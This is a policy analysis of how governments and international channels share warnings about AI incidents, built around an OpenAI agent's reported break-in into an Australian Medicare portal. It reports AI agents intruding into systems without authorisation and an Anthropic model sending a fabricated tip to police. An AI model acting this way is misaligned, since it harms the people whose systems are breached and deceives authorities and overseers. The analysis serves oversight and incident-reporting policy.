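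A separate 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems. These reports could reveal an AI agent's intrusion if the victim notices it. However, the government missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which the White House was still reviewing in November.

On 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. They also considered how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported, citing a statement from an administration spokesperson. The task force advises the administration, and the statement created no duty to report.

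The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack at all, since it caused no deaths or serious damage. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

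Australia has announced the most ambitious plans. On 10 November its government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three that affect developers:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents that include misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents.
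- Recommendation 4 is to explore protection for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. The model is an existing Australian rule that limits what officials can do with information a company volunteers after a cyber attack.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider new crimes, including one for a company whose model causes harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

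The government would also consider requiring AI companies to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, quickly report incidents to the government, give independent evaluators access, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

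The recommendations Australia has accepted do not yet create any duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), and the government plans to introduce its bill next year. OpenAI has told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it would support compulsory reporting.

Recommendations 4 and 8 conflict because a developer that finds a break-in by one of its agents will hesitate to report it if the report could start a criminal case. The government could bar prosecutors from using what the developer volunteered, while still letting them gather their own evidence. It could also punish a failure to report more heavily than the break-in itself.

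A deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the incident went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The writer, an executive at a security company, also criticises the mid-October American guidance on such incidents for addressing developers rather than victims. His company could benefit from more concern about victims, but he is right that an organisation that keeps good logs itself doesn't have to wait for the developer.

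### Governments that can't check for themselves

Even a prompt report is of limited use to a government that can't assess it. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that the United States and China both have this problem, so the alert channel the two countries agreed on in September could have little information to pass on.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has an estimated annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AISI. AISI's own published figure of £66 million a year is consistent with that estimate. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one, so CAISI has about $250,000 for each American model.

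| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main testing body | CAISI | AISI | No single one |
| Annual budget | About $15 million | Nearly $90 million | No comparable figure |
| Power over developers | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation | Strong, but split among several agencies |

The comparison understates American capacity, because the NSA and other agencies also examine models, partly in secret. But an allied CERT is more likely to see CAISI's results than the NSA's. Computing time is a modest part of the cost of some tests. A run on AISI's hardest range cost a few hundred dollars, while the range took five months to build, so a small budget mostly limits the number of people available to design good tests.

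AISI has no right to demand a model, even with a larger budget. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. The Australian inquiry wants to let companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A developer could avoid that condition by training elsewhere, so it would work better if several countries adopted it.

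The Chinese government has the authority that AISI lacks, but divides it among the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), the industry ministry (MIIT), the economic planning commission, the science ministry and others. Lee and Hedlin say that some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best specialists work at private institutes that can't demand a company's models or logs. They suggest that the internet regulator set the reporting rules and that technical bodies develop the tests. For the United States, they want compulsory testing and independent auditors chosen and paid by an industry association or a government agency.

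### When does sharing pay?

Suppose Chile and Poland could each send the other a useful warning. Receiving a warning is worth 3 points, and sending one loses the sender 1 point because it takes staff time and risks a leak. If both send, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2 points. In a second case, each country knows about attackers' servers on the other's territory. If both share what they know, they can shut down all the servers on the same day, before the attackers can move, which is worth 2 extra points to each.

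| What they do | Ordinary warnings (Chile, Poland) | Joint shutdown (Chile, Poland) |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Only Chile shares | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| Only Poland shares | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Neither shares | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With ordinary warnings, Chile does better by not sharing, whatever Poland does. Its payoff is 3 instead of 2 if Poland shares, and 0 instead of −1 if Poland doesn't. Poland is in the same position, so neither shares and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared.

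In the second case, if Poland shares, Chile gets 4 by sharing and 3 by keeping quiet. Sharing is now stable, because neither country gains by stopping. But silence is stable too, since a country that shares alone still loses a point. The two governments need a reason to expect each other to share, such as a treaty or a record of past sharing.

Repetition can rescue even the ordinary warnings. Suppose that after each exchange there is a chance p of another, and that each country stops sharing for good once the other has kept quiet. Sharing every time is worth 2/(1 − p) on average, while keeping quiet is worth 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing pays if

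2/(1 − p) ≥ 3, or p ≥ 1/3.

If a country can keep quiet twice before its partner notices, it gains 3 + 3p, and p has to be at least 0.58 for sharing to be at least as good. If the partner never notices, repeated dealings give the country no reason to share. Other countries can't tell how many zero-days an agency has kept, so regular meetings are more likely to improve the exchange of attack warnings than to get states to disclose their zero-days.

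Repeated exchanges also fail to sustain sharing if one side has too little to offer. If Chile's warnings were worth only half a point to Poland, Poland would lose half a point in every exchange, however long the relationship lasted. Many countries are in Chile's position with the United States, and may need to offer something else in return.

A neutral recipient, such as an international body that both countries trust, can reduce what a country loses by sharing if it removes names before passing on a report. That alone is not enough to make sharing the better choice. If Chile's loss from sharing fell from 1 to 0.25, it would get 2.75 by sharing and still get 3 by keeping quiet.

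The recipient can also hold each country's report until the other's arrives, and return it unopened if the other never comes. A country then can't receive a report without sharing one, and it loses nothing by sharing if the other side doesn't, so sharing makes sense even in a single exchange. The recipient would have to check that neither side had submitted worthless reports. Holding back an urgent warning would also put hospitals in danger, so this method suits test results and lessons from past incidents better than attacks in progress.

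### Warnings that teach attackers

The game leaves out the attackers, who may also learn from a warning. If every country that receives the warning blocks a criminal group's server, the group knows that someone has found it. An agency that waits a week before warning others may identify the rest of the network, but the group can keep harming victims during that week.

Secrecy about software flaws can also be justified. In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. A small group of companies prepared fixes in secret for about six months, and Intel said it knew of no attacks during that time. Publishing earlier would have exposed nearly everyone before most fixes were ready. But Intel did not tell the US government before the flaws became public in January 2018, even though it had told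 some customers, reportedly including Chinese companies. The risk of early publication did not justify withholding the information from the agencies that protect government computers.

Australia now has to make a similar choice about its own review. It has published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese has suggested this is for national security reasons. The report may well describe weaknesses that other old government portals share, so it could help officials who run those portals in other countries as well as attackers. The government could give those officials the relevant parts in confidence now and publish the rest once it has fixed the weaknesses.

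## Which international channels exist, and what can each carry?

Australia could share the unpublished parts of its Medicare review with its Five Eyes partners within hours and expect them to keep the contents secret. It has no comparable way to reach an official who runs a similar portal in Peru. The table compares the main international channels, along with some American and European rules that affect other countries.

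| Channel | Members | What it carries | Does it bind? | Speed | Can a recipient check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Five allied countries | Threat intelligence, joint advice | No | Hours, if the originator agrees | Partly, against its own intelligence |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | Test methods and results | No | Months | Yes, by repeating a test |
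| G7 talks | Seven governments and the EU | Terms of access for "trusted partners" | No | Set by the diplomatic calendar | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | US agencies and willing developers | New models before release, information on flaws | Not on developers | Up to 30 days before release | US agencies can, foreign ones can't |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Exploited flaws, severe incidents | Yes | First warning in 24 hours | Partly, authorities can demand documents |
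| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU | Serious incidents | Yes | "Without undue delay" | Yes, the AI Office can investigate |
| Paris Call | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 other bodies | Test results, early warnings | No | No deadline | In principle, through independent testers |
| United Nations | Nearly all states | Contacts, norms, scientific reports | Mostly no | Days for a contact, years for a rule | Rarely |
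| US–China channel | Two governments | Incident alerts, perhaps testing practice | No published obligation | Meant to be prompt, so far untested | No |

### Allies

The Five Eyes countries have exchanged secret intelligence since the 1940s. Their agencies have secure networks and know each other's rules, and an agency that receives a warning can compare it with what its own analysts have collected. Outsiders can't tell how much of this intelligence concerns AI, because the agencies publish little beyond joint advice such as the June statement.

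Membership does not entitle a country to American models, as Britain found when it asked for an exemption from the June order. And if a developer has not told its own government about an incident, the other four governments won't hear of it through this channel.

National AI institutes mainly exchange information about how to test models. Their network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same models and compare results. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including their ability to hack.

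An institute that doubts another institute's result can repeat the test if it can get the same version of the model, which is a more direct check than any other channel offers. But organising an exercise takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The network also has no power to obtain models for its members, so it could not have helped AISI when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests.

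The G7 has dealt with access more directly. Its leaders met the heads of AI companies at their summit in Évian, France, on 17 June, five days after the US order. The idea behind the talks on "trusted partners" is that close allies could count on access that other countries don't get. As far as is publicly known, the talks have not produced a list of partners or criteria for choosing them.

Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the same phrase to mean a small group of American companies. An ally would gain more from a written definition that said who qualifies and how much notice Washington must give before cutting a partner off.

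### American and European rules that reach abroad

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing before release, also provides for a clearinghouse to collect information and pass it to those who can act on it. If that helps a software maker fix a flaw sooner, a hospital in Kenya can install the same patch as one in the United States. The clearinghouse could also spot duplicate reports, which have wasted a lot of maintainers' time.

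A presidential order directs American agencies, so a foreign CERT can't use it to demand anything. American agencies could easily improve on this by telling allied CERTs when testing of a major new model begins. The notice would need only the model's name, its expected release date and a line about its hacking ability, and it could give the CERTs up to 30 days to prepare.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, from phones to industrial software. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller one. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same first two deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, and the final report is due a month later.

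The reports go through a single platform to ENISA and a national response team, which normally informs its counterparts elsewhere in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. Companies must also warn affected users, and one that has warned its German customers has little reason not to warn its Brazilian ones. But the 24-hour rule covers only flaws that attackers already use, which excludes most of those Mythos has found.

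Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers. A government outside the EU can benefit from an investigation, such as the one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, only if the Commission shares or publishes its findings.

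### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a joint text, published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version on the Dutch government's site, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives a reason for acting together that government speeches often skip: frontier models cross borders "in their development, deployment and impact", which makes the risks "inherently global". The signatories added that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of these risks alone.

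Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list from the Canadian prime minister's office. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society and research bodies also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

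The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, but none of their countries is on the list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first endorsers, which seems to be a mistake. The EU, which has the only binding reporting rules in the table, had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the Chinese government, Google and Meta have not signed either, although the text remains open to others.

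ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the commitments in the most detail. Governments, developers and researchers would agree on a common way to evaluate risks, using the AI institutes' existing work. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would help when two agencies report different numbers for the same model, as long as the format included the conditions of each test.

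The signatories also promised to strengthen early warnings and incident reporting, including for cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and to consider creating a dedicated international mechanism. Developers promised to disclose known risks, give qualified independent testers access and have a way to shut a model down. Governments said they would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

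Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. These could matter more than the other channels when a company would prefer to keep an incident quiet, because its employees may be the only people who know about it.

Libnanews (2026) points out that the appeal has no timetable and no penalties. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

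He is probably right about a company that has decided to hide something. But OpenAI and Anthropic hold much of the information that other governments lack, and their signatures give those governments a public promise to cite against them. The promise would be easier to enforce if signatories added deadlines, such as publishing the first test results by March and warning an affected government within three days of discovering a break-in.

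### The United Nations

Most countries belong to none of the small groups, so the UN may be the only forum where they have a seat. In 2015 UN member states endorsed eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. These include encouraging responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and not knowingly letting others use a state's territory for wrongful cyber acts. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over the UN's discussions on cyberspace in 2026.

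The UN's most practical tool is a directory of contacts that it opened in 2024. More than 100 states have named a diplomatic or technical official whom other governments can reach in an emergency, and the UN sends test messages to see who answers. A computer emergency response team (CERT) in Poland could use the directory to find the right person in Chile, but the directory does not oblige anyone to make contact.

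A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, will take effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. It will require members to keep a contact available around the clock to help with investigations. The treaty would help police pursue the people behind an attack, but when a malfunctioning AI agent breaks into a system, there may be no one who intended a crime.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who summarise the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year. Neither handles urgent warnings, and secret information shared with nearly 200 governments would soon leak.

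China nevertheless wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China has an interest in a forum where the United States and its allies are a minority, but Peru and Kenya have their own reasons to prefer a body they can take part in without a US invitation.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed it again on 20 September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. The state news report republished as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the discussion as a first dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism,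 according to Qin's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which both include these arrangements but word them differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
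| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference in wording may be only a matter of taste. It could still cause trouble if an American official decided that a fairly simple agent was not "SI" and did not need reporting. Analysts interviewed for CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the summit's working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

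On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep humans in command. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor keeping humans in command, so it is unclear whether Beijing had agreed to discuss either.

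EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* compared the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He worries that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

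The task is harder than the Cold War comparison suggests. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but it may not know when a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign power station, and neither may the company. An alert would have to pass from the developer to the US government, then to Beijing, then to the power station's operator. The trade officials who lead the dialogue would need colleagues from cyber agencies on duty at night.

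The two governments would also have to choose a threshold for reporting, and one based on the target could work better than one based on harm or one that covers every unauthorised access. For example, any unauthorised entry into a power grid, a hospital, a bank or a military network would require a call, even if the agent had done nothing there yet. Reporting only deaths or physical damage would leave out the early stage of an intrusion, when a warning can still prevent both, while reporting every unauthorised access might bury the serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones.

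### What is an alert worth?

The recipient of an alert also has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose China discovers 100 intrusions by American AI agents, of which 50 are accidents and 50 are deliberate attacks. The American government warns China about 40 of the accidents. For 10 of the attacks, it falsely tells China that the attack was an accident.

China then receives 50 messages, of which 40 are true, so an intrusion that comes with a message has an 80% chance of being an accident. Of the other 50 intrusions, which come without a message, 40 are attacks, so an intrusion without a message has an 80% chance of being an attack.

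If American developers notice accidents so slowly that Washington can warn China in time about only 10 of the 50, China receives 10 true messages and 10 false ones, and learns nothing from them. The channel could even do harm if Chinese officials don't realise how slow the developers are, because they would read silence as a sign of an attack when an accident is equally likely.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the channel depends on how quickly developers detect their own accidents. They also show why it matters that the channel has no way to verify alerts. A government could make its alerts more credible by handing over the agent's logs, though these might reveal how the model works.

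### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the APEC meeting that AI was almost entirely positive but needed watching. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

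These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound when the subject is a hotline, because two governments can warn each other about accidents without regulating anyone. The disagreement would matter much more if China asked for common rules on what a developer must do before releasing a model. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes such rules as the next topic.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more than those from September. The Chinese summary included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published one when Bloomberg wrote the article that The Straits Times ran as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The version from China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's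 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), describes Xi as speaking of human control in general and does not mention the military.

VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the military agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The reported agreement is therefore best treated as one official's description of a conversation.

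The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing within the trade mechanism. By early December, there was no clear public confirmation that the talks had taken place. They may have happened quietly, since the September round received little attention, or the governments may have postponed them.

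Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. It is unclear what they plan to do there about AI. They will have much else to discuss, because the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November and the trade truce expires on 10 January. China has extended its pause on some mineral export curbs but is keeping the option to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

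Keeping AI inside the trade talks gives it senior attention and regular meetings, but a dispute over chips could interrupt the AI dialogue. In Miami, the two presidents could reduce that risk by each naming an office that would stay in contact with the other whatever happened to tariffs.

### Would Australia have heard sooner?

The Medicare breach is a good test of these channels because Australia belongs to several of them. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but did not e-mail the government until 10 September, 29 days later. No reporting channel could have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI could not report the break-in before noticing it.

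| Channel | Could Australia have heard sooner? | From whom? | Under what duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Yes, if OpenAI had told a US agency | That agency | None |
| AI institutes | Unlikely, since they mainly compare tests | CAISI, if it knew | None |
| G7 | No, Australia is not a member | Nobody | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unlikely | A US agency, if it knew | None towards Australia |
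| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Nobody | None in this case |
| AI Act | Possibly, by up to 24 days | The EU's AI Office, if it chose to pass on a report | OpenAI's duty would be to the EU |
| Paris Call | No, it came too late | OpenAI, in a future case | A promise without a deadline |
| UN directory | Yes, if Washington had known | The US government | None |
| US–China channel | No | Nobody | None |

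The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover this case. Its reporting duties began one day after OpenAI's e-mail, and they apply to products sold in the EU, whereas the flaw was in an Australian government portal.

The figure for the AI Act is based on the assumption that OpenAI would have had to treat the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days, by 17 August. This is doubtful, because the agent was not a public product and did little damage. Even if OpenAI had reported the break-in, Australia would have depended on an official in Brussels deciding to call Canberra.

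Five Eyes is the most useful existing channel if an American agency knows about the incident. Its staff could have telephoned their Australian counterparts on 12 August, avoiding the 36-hour wait for someone to open a public inbox. But no rule required OpenAI to tell anyone.

Australia's planned reporting law could fill that gap. Under a 72-hour deadline, which New York and Illinois will use, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The government would still have to enforce the law against a company in California, which should be feasible while that company wants to do business in Australia. Enforcement would be harder against a developer with no Australian customers, so cooperation with its home government would matter more.

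### Counting arrangements

Australia's experience also suggests that counting memberships can be a misleading way to measure cooperation. Yi Zeng in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge led a team that assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published the results in November.

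The team used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess each country on 22 indicators in six dimensions. The indicators cover areas including laws, institutions, standards, testing, compliance, incident reporting and international cooperation. Most countries did relatively well on having institutions but worse on testing models, verifying developers' claims and holding developers accountable.

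Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The team also found especially clear gaps in joint exercises and in sharing risk information across borders.

These results fit the Medicare case, but they measure only arrangements that a researcher can find in public documents. They don't show whether a country that has signed an agreement and appointed a contact ever sends a warning, and they miss secret channels that some countries may use every day. Australia belonged to the Five Eyes and the AI institutes' network all summer, but still learned of the breach from an e-mail to a general inbox.

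The team cautions against reading its assessment as a ranking. The assessment excludes military AI, and its cut-off date came before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, the US–China agreement and the Paris Call. The team counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes harm, such as injury, property loss or an infringement of rights, so a break-in that exposed only aggregate statistics might count as a near miss.

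A better index would measure how countries use these channels. It could record how many warnings a country sent and received in a year, how long its contact took to answer a test message, and how many of its hospitals installed a patch within a week of an alert. Governments would have to supply some of these numbers, and they might be unwilling to.

Joint exercises would reveal weaknesses that documents can't, such as nobody having the right phone number. Officials from the United States and Australia could rehearse their response to a break-in by an AI agent, starting when a junior engineer at the developer notices something odd in a log.

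### Allies first, or rivals too?

A small group of allied agencies with similar rules can share the details of an unpatched flaw, while a large group would have to settle for a vague warning or risk a leak. Allies also find it easier to punish a member that breaks the rules, because they can withhold other kinds of cooperation. They can start before other countries agree, then admit new members as they prove reliable.

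Such a group will seem exclusive to other countries. If the allies share warnings only with each other, excluded countries have a reason to turn to Chinese models and Chinese definitions of an incident. The members may also miss attacks that begin elsewhere. The suspect in the ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks was probably in China, where only the Chinese police could arrest him.

Rivals also have the most to gain from an accident alert. If China found an American agent in its power grid, it might think the United States was preparing for war, whereas Canada would be annoyed but would hardly think that. The United States and China also build nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement missing either country would leave out many of the developers whose agents could cause the next accident.

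The objection to sharing information is that a rival can misuse it. American officials would not want to send an unpatched flaw to a Chinese ministry that may pass it to hackers, and Chinese officials have the same worry about the NSA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hold back even those.

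That seems the right place to start, because the two cases mostly concern different information. Details of unpatched flaws and intelligence sources should stay within small groups. Accident alerts and definitions of an incident are most useful when rivals share them, and finished patches should go to everyone. Rivals can also share some testing methods. SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which signed the Paris Call, also contributed to the index published by the World Internet Conference.

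Governments are already mixing channels in this way. The Netherlands signed the Paris Call on 9 November. On 25 November, its foreign minister and his Chinese counterpart agreed in Beijing that AI required international cooperation and that the UN should have a role, according to UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*. They agreed even though US restrictions still prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling China its newest chip-making machines.
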